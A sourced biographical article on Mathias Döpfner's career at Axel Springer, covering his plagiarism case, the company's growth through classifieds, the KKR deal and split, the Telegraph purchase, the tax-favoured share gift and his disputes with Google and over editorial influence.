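# Mathias Döpfner: from music critic to head of Axel Springer

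## Music critic, manager and newspaper editor, 1982 to 2001

Mathias Döpfner, born in Bonn in 1963, has been chief executive of the Berlin publishing company Axel Springer since January 2002. He and Friede Springer, the founder's widow, now own almost all of the company. In June 2026 it completed its purchase of Britain's Telegraph Media Group for £575 million in cash, according to Flashes & Flames' *Telegraph becomes Axel Springer flagship* (2026). The deal brought him new critics in Britain, including the former Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger, who writes in *Mathias Döpfner* (2026) that Döpfner has "ambitions to conquer the world".

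### Axel Springer and its German papers

The company dates from 1946, when Germany's occupying powers still decided who could publish. Its founder, also named Axel Springer (1912–1985), worked under a British licence in Hamburg. He had a clean political record, which few German publishers had, and a wartime hoard of paper, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Tower of Industries* (2019) puts at 400 tons. He started a radio guide, Hör Zu!, and a local daily, the Hamburger Abendblatt, and spent the profits on two national papers.

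The publisher Axel Springer modelled Bild on Britain's Daily Mirror. The tabloid runs short texts under very large headlines and mixes celebrity gossip, investigations and political campaigns. By 1953 it was the best-selling newspaper in Europe. Its daily print sales fell from 4.2 million in 2000 to 1.4 million in 2019, still the highest in Germany. Gerhard Schröder, chancellor from 1998 to 2005, once said he needed only Bild, its Sunday edition and television to govern.

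Axel Springer, the company's founder, bought Die Welt. It had begun as a newspaper for the whole British occupation zone, according to Reporterzy.info's *History of Die Welt*, and it became the company's serious broadsheet. It has always been far smaller than Bild, and in 2019 its paid weekday print circulation was about 100,000.

The company's founder, Axel Springer, used his papers to promote his politics, above all German reunification. In the late 1960s Bild ran a long campaign against the student protest movement. When a labourer with far-right ties shot the movement's best-known figure, Rudi Dutschke, in April 1968, protesters blamed Springer, set fire to delivery vans at the Berlin headquarters and stormed Bild's offices in Munich, where two people died. Columbia Journalism Review traces the company's reputation as a conservative stronghold to those weeks. The founder also wrote down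 his political principles, including recognition of Israel's right to exist, and employees still had to sign an updated version in 2019. So when Döpfner joined the company in the 1990s, he knew that it had stated political positions.

He worked there first as an editor-in-chief and then as a member of the management board. An editor-in-chief is responsible for the content of one title and decides what goes on the front page, whom the newsroom hires and what line the comment pages take. The management board (*Vorstand*) runs the whole company. Its members divide the money between titles and decide which ones to buy, merge, sell or close, while a separate supervisory board appoints them and oversees their work. Editors influence sales, but they don't set the cover price, run the advertising department or choose how long an owner will tolerate losses. These limits matter when judging Döpfner's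 three editorships, because all three papers had money trouble before he arrived.

### Studies and first jobs

Döpfner studied musicology, German literature and theatre studies in Frankfurt, and he also studied in Boston, probably jazz at Berklee College of Music. Columbia Journalism Review names Berklee, and the entry *Mathias Döpfner* in a database of German media owners names both the school and the subject. He had also played bass in a soul band as a teenager. But neither account of Berklee gives a date or mentions a degree, and the short biography published by CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the University of Cambridge, gives only "Boston". Columbia Journalism Review also puts both the musicology degree and Berklee before his first newspaper job in 1982, which is hard to believe because he only turned 19 that January.

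That first job was as a music critic for a supplement of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), one of Germany's leading national dailies. He began as a freelancer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mathias Döpfner, digital counterrevolutionary* (2014) gives his age at the time as 18, which would place his start in the first days of 1982 or a little earlier.

The biographies disagree about the next ten years. *Mathias Döpfner*, a profile in the business magazine European CEO, lists him as FAZ correspondent in Brussels and then as manager of a subsidiary of Winderstein, a concert agency. The media-owners database lists the same two posts in the same order, but neither source dates them. CRASSH gives dates but lists a different job, director of a PR agency from 1988 to 1990. It lists nothing between then and 1992 and does not mention Brussels.

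CRASSH's biography is the better guide because it is the only one of the three with dates. None of them lists both a PR agency and a Winderstein subsidiary, so these are probably the same job. The other two biographies list the Brussels posting ahead of the agency, which would put it before 1988, but it could also fit in the gap between 1990 and 1992 in CRASSH's version. Döpfner was probably a critic from 1982, then a PR manager for two years from 1988, and received his doctorate in 1990.

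In 1992 he moved to Gruner + Jahr, the Bertelsmann group's Hamburg magazine company, which published Stern. He worked first in Paris, on the staff of Axel Ganz, the director for international business, and later in Hamburg as assistant to the chief executive, Gerd Schulte-Hillen. Döpfner has called his route from musician to head of a media company "very unusual, very un-German", but his years at Gruner + Jahr make it look less unusual. By the time he edited his first newspaper, at 31, he had managed a small firm and seen from the chief executive's office how a large publisher was run. Gruner + Jahr had also bought the first two papers he edited.

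### The doctoral thesis

Döpfner's thesis, submitted at the University of Frankfurt in 1990 and published the following year, was about music criticism in Germany after 1945. In the main part, about 250 pages long, he interpreted published reviews using a common analytical scheme. An earlier chapter, on pages 29 to 50, covered the history of German music criticism up to 1945.

The short chapter led to plagiarism allegations three decades later. In February 2022 Martin Heidingsfelder, who investigates plagiarism in German dissertations, sent the university six suspect passages. In May Stefan Weber, an Austrian lecturer who does similar work, added a longer report with as many as 29, depending on how one counts. Most of the suspected borrowing came from a dissertation that Helmut Andres had written in Greifswald in 1938. Weber found this ironic because Döpfner, in his own thesis, had dismissed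 Andres's study as superficial and as a mouthpiece for fascist cultural ideology.

The university's misconduct committee brought in a musicologist, heard Döpfner's lawyers and reached its decision in December 2022. In the written version, dated 19 January (Goethe-Universität Frankfurt, 2023), the committee formally found academic misconduct that went beyond careless referencing. In several places, Döpfner had used Andres's wording or ideas without acknowledgement. For instance, he described the composer and journalist Johann Friedrich Reichardt purely through the famous men Reichardt had dealt with (Goethe, Fichte, Pestalozzi, Kant), and Andres had used practically the same list. The committee thought nobody would arrive at that description independently.

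The committee also found blind citations, which are references to works the author has not consulted. Döpfner's bibliography listed three titles that he never cited in the text. The committee concluded that he had copied the entries from Andres, partly because they repeated some of Andres's mistakes in the titles. Döpfner's lawyers argued that a scholar who cites an original need not also cite the book that led him to it. The committee accepted this rule but held that it protects only an author who has consulted the original.

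The committee sided with Döpfner on other points. Weber's most serious charge was that Döpfner had committed "structural plagiarism" by discussing the historical critics in largely the same order as Andres. The committee answered that the order was chronological, from the Baroque to the Romantics, and that one could hardly tell the story differently. It found that many of the other passages only reported facts that everyone in the field knew. It also held that a source's Nazi-era origin has no bearing on whether someone has plagiarised it.

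Döpfner kept the degree because, under a test set by Germany's Federal Administrative Court, a university may revoke a doctorate only if plagiarism marks the thesis as a whole, by its quantity or its weight. The committee found that no more than 5% of the text was affected. It found nothing wrong with the main part, which a music journal had reviewed favourably in 1992 and which the standard German music encyclopaedia cites at length. The first examiner, Winfried Kirsch, had already marked the historical chapter down in his original report, as written without inner commitment and clearly below the level of the rest. The committee therefore concluded that the thesis could "still" count as Döpfner's own achievement. It refused to drop the case as trivial, but issued no separate reprimand, reasoning that this would add nothing for a person who works outside academia. The university therefore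 did not clear Döpfner, though saying that he plagiarised his doctorate overstates the result.

### Three editorships

In April 1994 Döpfner became editor-in-chief of the Wochenpost, a Berlin weekly that had sold a million copies a week in the GDR and always sold out. After reunification Gruner + Jahr bought it together with the British publisher Robert Maxwell and relaunched it nationwide. Three months before Döpfner took over, Steve Crawshaw described the paper in The Independent (*Young magazines challenge German publishing world*, 1994) as reflective in style and close to the Hamburg weekly Die Zeit. He reported that its distinctively eastern coverage had won much praise, though critics complained that it wrote only about the woes of the east. It sold around 100,000 copies, and its managers estimated that they needed another 50,000 readers to break even.

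Döpfner had about two years to raise the Wochenpost's sales. By 1996 the paper was struggling. He left for Hamburg that year, and it ceased publication in late December. It is hard to say how much of this was his doing. When he took over, sales were a third below what the paper needed, two other new weeklies had just appeared, and western readers mostly bought western titles. European CEO, which praises his later work, mentions that he held the post but no results from it.

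Döpfner next edited the Hamburger Morgenpost, from 1996 to 1998. It was a local tabloid, the oldest in the Federal Republic, and sold 400,000 copies in its best years. The Social Democratic Party owned it until 1980, and Gruner + Jahr bought it in 1986.

The most detailed account of the paper in this period is Günter Frech's hostile article *Letzte Ausfahrt Hamburg* (1999), written for the left-wing weekly Jungle World. It covers the paper's sale in October 1999, a year and a half after Döpfner had left. The paper was selling 140,000 copies a day. Gruner + Jahr had reportedly put about 140 million marks into it over 13 years without ever making a profit, and according to a leak the buyers paid five million. Gerd-Peter Hohaus, who had worked there for 25 years, told Frech that the owners had driven away tens of thousands of readers with silly layout experiments and by swapping the paper's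 left-liberal outlook for "neoliberal" frippery.

Hohaus was talking about the Gruner + Jahr years in general, and Frech never mentions Döpfner, so that last phrase may not refer to him, even though it would fit his later enthusiasm for free markets. In a farewell note to its owner, the newsroom counted nine editors-in-chief in those 13 years, Döpfner among them, and as many concepts. It is fairly certain that neither he nor anyone else made the paper profitable.

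Axel Springer made Döpfner editor-in-chief of Die Welt, a national daily, in March 1998, although the numbers at his two previous papers were not an obvious reason to promote him.

Die Welt was prestigious but had little else to offer shareholders. When Döpfner's predecessor, Thomas Löffelholz, was editor, a satirical column in Jungle World called the paper highly superfluous and a drag on the dividend, and said it sold 1,200 copies in Berlin. That figure comes from satire, but the paper was known to be weak in Berlin. Döpfner set about changing both its content and its look. One sign of his ambition was the appointment of Christoph Stölzl, who had run the German Historical Museum for twelve years and took over the culture pages in late 1999. Jungle World's *’Welt’-Kultur mit neuem Chef* (1999) treated the move as a consolation prize. Stölzl had wanted to head Berlin's great museums foundation,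 but had spoiled his chances by praising Helmut Kohl's cultural policy a few days before Kohl lost the 1998 election. He was still an unusual hire for a newspaper, and the choice fits an editor who had come from the arts pages himself.

European CEO gives the most favourable verdict on these years. It says Döpfner fundamentally improved Die Welt and that the Die Welt division made a profit for the first time in its history. If true, that would be remarkable for an editorship of little more than two years, and it is the strongest claim anyone makes for him as an editor.

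This claim calls for caution because the magazine gives no figure or year. It is also unreliable on basic facts, placing Döpfner at university in the 1960s, when he was a small child. In the spring of 2003, Bruno Engelin still described Die Welt as a loss-making paper in *Weg mit der Welt!*, another polemic in Jungle World. By then Axel Springer had merged its newsroom with that of the Berliner Morgenpost, a local daily from the same house. European CEO calls the merger controversial and counts it among the measures Döpfner took, by then on the board, to stem the company's losses. The merger suggests that Die Welt's finances had not securely recovered.

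Both accounts could be right. German newspaper advertising peaked in 2000, and a division that made money then could easily have been losing it again by 2003. In that case the profit was real but short-lived, and owed a good deal to the market. Whether the paper's content and design improved is a matter of taste, but praise for them has drawn less disagreement than the claim about profit.

In July 2000 Döpfner left the newsroom to run the multimedia division on Axel Springer's management board. In October he also took charge of the newspapers, which made him responsible for Bild and the paper he had just been editing.

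## Digital growth, KKR and control of the company, 2002 to 2026

Döpfner became chief executive in January 2002, after a year in which Axel Springer lost just under €200 million. As a member of the management board he had already begun to cut costs and sell loss-making subsidiaries, and the company returned to profit in 2002. He was already chief executive when that year began, so European CEO is wrong to say that the recovery won him the job.

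### Buying the small ads

For decades, small ads for jobs, flats and cars had paid for a large part of newspaper journalism. After 2000 they moved to specialised websites, and publishers lost that income. Estate agents pay to list flats where most tenants look, and tenants look where most flats are listed, so one or two sites tend to win each market. Those sites can then raise their prices, while an extra listing costs them almost nothing. Döpfner responded by making Axel Springer an owner of such sites.

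Axel Springer launched the property site Immonet in 2002 and took over the job site StepStone in 2009. In 2010 it offered $636 million for SeLoger, a leading French property site. When the shareholders refused, it raised the offer to $735 million within three days. In 2012 it bought the British job site Totaljobs and brought the US investor General Atlantic into a joint company for its classifieds.

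Döpfner also bought into affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. Axel Springer and the Swiss company PubliGroupe acquired the network Zanox in 2007. Axel Springer then bought a majority of Digital Window in 2009 and acquired Buy.at, an AOL subsidiary, in 2010. By about 2011, online business brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, according to the magazine European CEO.

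In 2013 he sold the regional newspapers, women's magazines and television magazines to the Funke group for €920 million. The sale included the Berliner Morgenpost, Hör Zu and the Hamburger Abendblatt. Profits from the last two had paid for the founder's national papers. Döpfner kept Bild and Die Welt, and the company bought the television news channel N24 and combined it with Die Welt.

Axel Springer's two national papers began charging online readers, Die Welt in December 2012 and Bild in June 2013, while most German newspapers still gave their articles away. In central and eastern Europe, the company had pooled its business with the Swiss publisher Ringier in a joint venture that published leading tabloids in Poland, Hungary and three other countries.

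### How much of the growth was journalism

By Axel Springer's own account, digital revenue rose from €117 million around the start of Döpfner's tenure to €2.3 billion, and the digital business went from an operating loss of €12 million to an operating profit of €620 million. The later figures are probably for 2019, when total revenue was €3.11 billion. If so, digital business made up about 74% of revenue that year.

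The profit figure is adjusted EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, excluding one-off items. This measure makes companies that grow by buying others look more profitable, because it leaves out interest on money borrowed for the purchases and the gradual writing-down of the prices paid. After those costs and taxes, the group's net income in 2019 was €135 million.

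Most of the operating profit came from classifieds. In the company's accounts for 2018, the last full year before KKR's offer, classifieds had revenue of about €1.2 billion and adjusted EBITDA of nearly €490 million. That was less than 40% of the group's revenue but about two thirds of its adjusted EBITDA, which was about €740 million. The news business, print and online, had higher revenue, about €1.5 billion, but earned less than half as much as classifieds.

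Digital journalism must therefore have made up only a small part of the €620 million, especially since the total also includes the affiliate networks and Idealo, a price-comparison service. The company became digital under Döpfner mainly by adding businesses that employ hardly any journalists.

### Business Insider and Politico

Axel Springer put money back into journalism by buying American publishers. In 2015 it tried to buy the Financial Times but lost it to the Japanese publisher Nikkei. Two months later Axel Springer agreed to pay $343 million for another 88% of Business Insider, a New York website for business and technology news, which brought its holding to 97%. In October 2020 Axel Springer and its new American subsidiary bought Morning Brew, a publisher of business newsletters, for around $75 million.

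Politico, the Washington political news company, was a much larger purchase. Axel Springer had run Politico Europe as a joint venture with the American owners since 2014. In October 2021 it bought the whole business for more than $1 billion, including the other half of Politico Europe and the technology site Protocol, which it closed a year later. The deal led to disputes with Politico's staff over Axel Springer's political principles. Politico sells expensive subscriptions to lobbyists, companies and public bodies that need to follow legislation closely, which makes it less dependent on advertising than Bild or Business Insider.

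### KKR and the departure from the stock exchange

By 2019 Döpfner wanted to spend heavily on the job and property sites, which would hold down profits for several years. Stock-market investors tend to sell when a company announces such a plan, and a falling share price makes it harder to buy other companies. Private equity firms such as KKR usually hold a company for some years and earn their return when they sell it, so weak profits in the meantime matter less to them.

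In June 2019 KKR offered shareholders €63 a share, about 40% above the price before news of the talks came out. The offer valued the company at €6.8 billion. Friede Springer and Döpfner kept their shares. KKR ended up with about 36% of the company, and CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension money, with about 13%. Axel Springer left the stock exchange in the spring of 2020.

The small shareholders got a good price but gave up any share in later growth. KKR got a large stake in two strong marketplace businesses, and Friede Springer got a well-funded partner that had agreed not to force major decisions on her. Döpfner no longer had to defend his spending to the stock market every quarter. Group revenue was €3.1 billion in 2019, and mediadb.eu's *The 10 Largest German Media and Knowledge Groups 2023* (2024) gives a figure of about €4 billion for 2023. Part of the increase came from the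 purchase of Politico.

### The split

In September 2024 the owners announced they would divide the company, and completed the split in April 2025. KKR and CPP Investments took majority control of StepStone and of Aviv, the group of property sites. Friede Springer and Döpfner kept Bild, Die Welt, Politico, Business Insider and Idealo, as well as 10% of each classifieds business. The deal valued the media company at €3.5 billion and the classifieds businesses at €10 billion.

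Almost three quarters of the value in these valuations lay in classifieds, another indication of where the growth had come from. Together the valuations come to twice the €6.8 billion of 2019, but the later total probably includes debt and the earlier one covers only the shares, so the comparison would overstate the growth under KKR. Debt would also explain why the two investors, who owned 49% of the group, left with most of the €10 billion part. Those terms look too generous unless they also took on most of the borrowing.

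To make the company independent, Döpfner gave up its most profitable business. He and Friede Springer now hold 95% of the remaining company, and the other 5% belongs to the founder's grandson Axel Sven Springer and the Friede Springer Foundation. When the owners announced the plan, Steffen Grimberg wrote in the Berlin daily taz that it would make Döpfner practically the sole ruler and the company even more of a club for his friends.

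### From employee to co-owner

Döpfner acquired his stake in Axel Springer in stages. Friede Springer gave him his first shares in 2012, and he bought more with borrowed money. He later sold a tenth of his holding to repay that debt, which left him with 2.8%, according to W&V's *Döpfner und Wiele machen Millionen mit Springer Aktien*. In September 2020 Friede Springer announced that she would sell him a further 4.1% and give him 15%.

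| How he got the shares | Stake | Value at the price of the 4.1% sale |
|---|---|---|
| Held before the 2020 agreement (partly an earlier gift) | 2.8% | about €190 million |
| Bought from Friede Springer | 4.1% | €276 million |
| Gift from Friede Springer | 15% | about €1 billion |
| Total | 21.9% | about €1.5 billion |

The sale price implies a value of about €6.7 billion for the whole company, almost exactly what KKR had offered, so he seems to have paid the going rate for the shares he bought. But more than two thirds of his stake came from a single gift.

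Friede Springer also transferred to Döpfner the voting rights of the 22% stake she kept. This gave him 44% of the votes while KKR and CPP Investments were still shareholders. If the arrangement still applies, he now has 95%. She said at the time that she wanted to be sure the company would be in the right hands, meaning his, if anything happened to her. Döpfner said he had always wanted an entrepreneur's restless sleep and had never wanted to be only a manager. Skai.gr's *Axel Springer* (2026) reprinted both statements when the tax treatment of the gift became news.

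### The tax on the gift

That news came from a leak at Deutsche Bank. Some 70 media organisations worked through 15 million stolen documents, as finews.ch's *Katastrophe für die Deutsche Bank und den Journalismus* (2026) describes. Der Spiegel used the documents to reconstruct how the bank and various advisers had planned the gift. Many other outlets repeated the account, but they all draw on the same documents, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

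At German rates, a gift of €1 billion to someone outside the family would normally cost about €500 million in tax. However, if the recipient of a large business cannot pay the tax from their private wealth, the tax office can reduce the bill, even to nothing. *Πώς ο CEO του εκδοτικού οίκου Axel Springer απέκτησε το 22%* (Vasilis Dounis, 2026) summarises how Der Spiegel thinks Döpfner used this rule. He had earned millions for years and owned several properties, but at the relevant time he also had large debts because he had borrowed to buy the 4.1%.

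This explanation is incomplete, because someone who buys shares on credit owns shares worth as much as the loan and is no poorer. The purchase can lower the tax only if the tax office counts the loan and ignores the shares. The plan probably worked this way, since German law excludes from the test any assets that would themselves qualify for business relief, and a block of shares can qualify.

The sharpest attack came from Jürgen Trittin, a former Green environment minister. In *Der arme, arme Reiche*, Trittin (2026) calculated that the €500 million would have paid 600 police officers in Berlin for ten years. He also wrote that Deutsche Bank, after doing the planning, refused Döpfner the loan because it doubted that the publisher's earnings would cover the repayments. If so, Döpfner borrowed from another lender. Trittin conceded that Döpfner had kept to the law, and blamed the Christian Democrats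 and Social Democrats for writing it.

Politicians from both of those parties also criticised the exemptions, according to dpa-AFX's *Nach Döpfner-Schenkung* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Milliardengeschenk für Springer-Chef Döpfner* (2026) was more careful than Trittin and called the gift only "presumably" largely tax-free. This wording is better because German tax assessments are confidential and a bank's plan does not prove what the tax office decided. finews.ch considered much of the leaked material old and found hardly any new evidence of crime in it.

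A serious argument for the relief is that, without it, Döpfner would probably have had to sell about half of the gift, or 7.5% of the company, to pay the tax, and KKR was an obvious buyer. Lawmakers wanted to spare businesses such forced sales. The argument is weaker for a recipient who could have been given fewer shares, or the same shares over a longer period, and who took on the debt just before the test.

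### The Telegraph

Döpfner has argued that a company owned by its chief executive and the founder's widow can decide quickly. The Telegraph was the first large test of this. Axel Springer had considered buying the paper in 2004, when the Barclay family bought it. In June 2023 Lloyds Bank took control of the Telegraph group to recover the family's debts, and the sale then took three years. RedBird IMI, a fund backed by money from the United Arab Emirates, seemed about to buy the group until a revolt led by the Telegraph's editor, Chris Evans, helped persuade the government to change the law on foreign state ownership of newspapers.

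In March 2026 Axel Springer agreed to buy the Telegraph for £575 million, displacing DMGT, the publisher of the Daily Mail. It completed the purchase on 30 June, after regulators in Britain, Ireland and Austria approved it. Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, counts at least four serious contenders over the three years of the sale. The company promised to protect the paper's editorial independence and British identity, and Evans welcomed owners who he said shared its values.

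Under four months is fast for this sale, but Axel Springer faced fewer regulatory obstacles than its rivals because it had no government money behind it and, unlike DMGT, owned no other British national newspaper. The company had also moved quickly under its earlier owners. It bought Business Insider while Axel Springer was listed on the stock exchange, and with KKR as a shareholder it completed the Politico purchase within about two months of announcing it.

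The new ownership probably affected what Döpfner could buy more than how fast he could buy it. The Telegraph cost almost a fifth of the media company's €3.5 billion valuation, and KKR, which needs to sell its investments at a profit after some years, might well have refused to put so much into a newspaper. Deciding quickly also doesn't help against a richer bidder. Rusbridger writes that Döpfner reportedly offered about $120 million in 2025 for The Free Press, Bari Weiss's American opinion site, and lost it to the Ellison family, who reportedly paid $150 million.

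### Admirers and critics of his business record

Axel Springer marked its 80th anniversary in July 2026 with a press release that called its transformation a German success story. Rusbridger reports that Döpfner's admirers see him as a visionary who takes chances others would not dare to imagine. The classifieds are good evidence for their view. Many newspaper publishers lost their small ads to outsiders and spent the next twenty years cutting staff. Döpfner took over a company with a heavy loss and bought into the businesses that were replacing its old income. The owners were later able to exchange those businesses for almost complete control of the newspapers. The Norwegian company Schibsted had moved into such businesses earlier, but few publishers did so on such a scale.

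His critics question his business sense, and their best example is the mail carrier PIN. Axel Springer bought control of it in 2007 to compete with Deutsche Post in delivering letters. PIN depended on low wages, and when Germany decided to introduce a minimum wage for postal workers, Axel Springer stopped funding the company and wrote off more than €500 million, well over twice the 2001 loss he had inherited. Critics can also point out that much of the growth he is praised for came from acquisitions, and that he has since given up most of the business that produced it.

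PIN was an expensive mistake, but the classifieds earned far more than it cost, so his admirers have the stronger case on the company's finances up to 2025. His record as a publisher of profitable digital journalism is harder to judge, because classifieds supplied most of the profit for years and the company has not had to publish the detailed results expected of a listed group since 2020. Bild, Politico and The Telegraph now have to make money with only Idealo and a few smaller businesses to support them.

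## Google, the publishers' association and disputes over editorial influence

While Döpfner was building up Axel Springer's websites, he publicly warned about the American companies that sent them many of their visitors. He came to the subject through an older interest in political freedom. In autumn 2010, as a visiting professor of media at Cambridge, he gave three lectures titled "Freedom and the Digital Revolution". They covered the Germans' difficult relationship with freedom, the erosion of freedom worldwide, and digitisation. He called digitisation the fourth great cultural revolution and examined its effects on privacy, journalism and press freedom.

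He took the argument further in his book *Die Freiheitsfalle* ("The Freedom Trap", 2011). He argued that democracies can lose their freedom by failing to defend it, or betray it by defending it with the wrong means. He thought the internet could help or harm freedom, because citizens use it to criticise those in power and those in power use it to watch citizens. By 2014 he was most worried about Google.

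### The letter to Google

On 3 April 2014 the FAZ published "Fear of Google", an article by Robert Maier, founder of the Berlin start-up Visual Meta. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied in the same paper on 9 April. According to The Independent, he welcomed a new advertising partnership with Axel Springer and accused Maier of attacking "the entire internet and its magic". He also warned that heavy-handed regulation could create an "innovation desert" in Europe, according to the Benton Institute's *In Germany, Strong Words Over Google's Power*. Axel Springer had owned most of Visual Meta since 2011, so it had an interest in the dispute before Döpfner joined in.

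His open letter to Schmidt appeared on 17 April. Gurstein (2014) forwarded it to a mailing list as *An open letter to Eric Schmidt*, with an introduction in which the FAZ called it the first time a German manager had confessed his company's total dependence on Google. "We are afraid of Google," Döpfner wrote in the *Letter from Mathias Döpfner, CEO of Axel Springer*. Google had 91.2% of the German search market, and Axel Springer also relied on it to sell leftover advertising space. When Google changed an algorithm, one of the publisher's subsidiaries lost 70% of its traffic within days. He added, with some sarcasm, that it was certainly a coincidence that this subsidiary competed with Google.

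Much of the letter was about competition. Döpfner accused Google of listing its own services above those of rivals, even when Google's had fewer visitors, until the better position brought them more. The European Commission, which had received complaints about this in 2010, was considering a settlement that would let the disadvantaged rivals buy places in a new advertising window at the top of the page. He compared the arrangement to protection money.

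He also feared what Google could do with its data. Schmidt had said that people who want to hide something they are doing perhaps shouldn't be doing it, and Döpfner thought such attitudes belonged in dictatorships. He also cited reports that Google was planning large ships and floating workplaces, and asked whether it wanted a "superstate" beyond the reach of any government.

Döpfner asked Google to rank results by clear, quantitative criteria and to disclose every change to its algorithms. He wanted it to stop storing IP addresses, delete cookies after each session and save data on people's behaviour only if they asked it to. He also urged the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, to reconsider the settlement. He asked Schmidt whether it was wise to wait until a serious politician demanded that Google be broken up, though he did not quite demand this himself.

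Google (2014) answered its European critics that September in a post headed "We built Google for users, not websites". It defended showing offers directly, arguing that links to specialised search engines make people type their query again. That autumn Schmidt pointed out that Bild got about 70% of its traffic directly and only a little over 10% from search. This was a good reply to Döpfner's claim that much quality journalism reached its readers mainly through Google. But few news sites are as well known as Bild, and a price-comparison site depends far more on search.

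Döpfner's competition complaint has held up best. Almunia abandoned the settlement in the same month, and in 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Axel Springer also stood to gain a great deal from the complaint. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million in damages to Idealo, the company's price-comparison service.

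The passage about ships was the weakest. Google had already said they were floating spaces for showing new technology, and it soon gave them up. The demand to publish every algorithm change also had an obvious drawback, since spammers would have used the announcements to manipulate search results.

The letter made Döpfner what Columbia Journalism Review called "a kind of international spokesman for the organized resistance to Big Tech". A speech published by WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, called him the most innovative and courageous of European publishers. He told the interviewer Alain Elkann that he had wanted to start a public debate about technology monopolies. In *Google power* (Knigge, 2014), he admitted that he still used Google. In 2021 he wrote another open letter, to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, asking the EU to stop platforms from storing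 personal data for commercial use.

### A right to charge for extracts

German publishers already had a law that they hoped would make Google pay. Since August 2013, the press publishers' right had given each publisher control over the commercial use of its articles online by search engines and similar services. It lasted for a year after publication and covered parts of articles as well as whole ones. Ordinary copyright gave publishers little protection against these services because it covers a passage only if it is original enough, and a search result usually contains just a headline, a line or two of text and perhaps a small picture. The new right exempted single words and the "smallest text extracts", but parliament did not say how long such an extract could be.

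Axel Springer and many other publishers assigned their rights to a collecting society, VG Media, which was to charge Google a share of its revenue. Google refused to pay. In October 2014 it said it would show only headlines from VG Media's members unless they let it use extracts for free. Most agreed, but Axel Springer withheld permission for four of its sites, those of Die Welt, Computer Bild, Sport Bild and Auto Bild.

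Traffic to the four sites from Google's search results fell by almost 40%, and traffic from Google News by almost 80%. After about two weeks, Axel Springer gave Google permission for these sites free of charge as well. Döpfner said that the company would otherwise have shot itself out of the market.

These percentages cover only visitors arriving from Google. If search traffic fell by 40%, a site that got a tenth of its visitors from search, roughly Bild's share, would lose about 4% of its total visitors, while a site that got half from search would lose 20%.

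Döpfner saw the result as proof of Google's power. It is also good evidence for Google's view that extracts help publishers, since far fewer people clicked without them. The publishers' plan failed because they compete with one another. A reader who found only a bare headline from Die Welt could click on a fuller result from another paper, and Google lost very little. Publishers could hardly charge for extracts when they lost so many readers by withholding them. In 2015 Germany's Federal Cartel Office declined to open proceedings against Google over the matter.

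In September 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that the German law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the Commission of the draft. By then the EU had adopted its own version in Article 15 of the copyright directive of April 2019. It gives publishers in every member state two years of protection, applies to commercial online services in general and entitles journalists to a share of the income. Links, single words and "very short extracts" remain free to use, but how long such an extract can be is still disputed.

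The publishers now had a valid law, but the directive does not oblige a platform to show extracts or buy a licence. When VG Media's successor, Corint Media, asked Google for €420 million for 2022, Google offered €3.2 million. In 2023 the two sides agreed that Google would provisionally pay €3.2 million a year, less than 1% of what Corint had asked for, while arbitrators considered the case.

### The BDZV and the Reichelt case

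Döpfner campaigned for the directive partly as president of the BDZV, the German association of newspaper and digital publishers, a post he took up in July 2016. The BDZV negotiates pay with the journalists' unions and lobbies on issues such as copyright, tax and broadcasting law. Under Döpfner, it wanted the public broadcasters, which every household pays for, to publish less text online, where they competed with newspapers' paid articles. In 2017 he said that having only state television and a state press online would be more suited to North Korea. The remark angered the broadcasters. The following year the German states agreed that the broadcasters' websites should concentrate on video and audio.

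The association also won a reduced rate of VAT for digital newspapers, in force from December 2019. The newspaper taz noted that the association's demand to abolish VAT on newspapers altogether had still not been met in 2023.

His presidency ran into trouble over Julian Reichelt, the editor-in-chief of Bild. In March 2021 Der Spiegel reported accusations that Reichelt had promoted young female employees in exchange for sex. He denied abusing his power. Axel Springer brought in outside lawyers, concluded that his mistakes did not justify dismissal, and let him return after less than two weeks. In October The New York Times published new details, and the company dismissed him the next day, saying that he had not kept his private and professional life separate and had not told the board the truth. It later sued him to recover his severance pay. They settled out of court in August 2023, taz reported.

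The New York Times article also included a private message that Döpfner had sent to the writer Benjamin von Stuckrad-Barre during the first investigation, when Covid restrictions were in force. In it he praised Reichelt as the last journalist in Germany with the courage to resist a new authoritarian state, which he likened to the GDR, communist East Germany, and described nearly all the others as propaganda assistants. Döpfner replied that the newspaper had taken the message out of context, that he had been exaggerating ironically, and that he did not think the Federal Republic resembled the GDR.

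Döpfner's remark about other journalists was at least as awkward for him as BDZV president as the one about the state, because many of them worked for the association's members. He apologised to the association and kept his post. In February 2022 the Financial Times reported that he had suspected a plot behind the complaints against Reichelt, and the Funke group, which had bought Axel Springer's regional papers, called for new leadership at the BDZV. At the end of May Döpfner announced that he would step down that autumn, two years before his term ended. He cited the growing demands of Axel Springer's international business, especially since it had bought Politico. This is plausible, but the loss of support among large members probably mattered too. In April 2023 taz reported that two men from the regional papers Nordsee-Zeitung and Die Harke were to succeed him.

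### The messages in Die Zeit

In the same month the weekly Die Zeit published a much larger collection of Döpfner's private messages and emails. Some were insulting. He called East Germans either communists or fascists and wrote abusively about "intolerant Muslims". He also wrote that he was all for climate change and that people should adapt to it rather than fight it.

Döpfner's messages to Reichelt about the 2021 federal election matter more for his record as a publisher. After a dinner with Christian Lindner, leader of the Free Democrats (FDP), a small pro-business party, Döpfner urged Reichelt to do more for the party. "Please strengthen the FDP," he wrote two days before the vote. He hoped a strong FDP could enter a coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens and then bring it down, making way for a government led by the Christian Democrats.

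Döpfner apologised in a statement in Bild to people whom his words had hurt or offended. He explained that when he was angry or very happy, he sent unguarded messages to people he trusted, who would know how he meant them. He denied having prejudices against East Germans, but said that the strength of the far left and far right there had disappointed him. In 2022, The Washington Post had reported an email in which he suggested praying for Donald Trump's re-election. He first denied that the email existed, then said he had meant it ironically.

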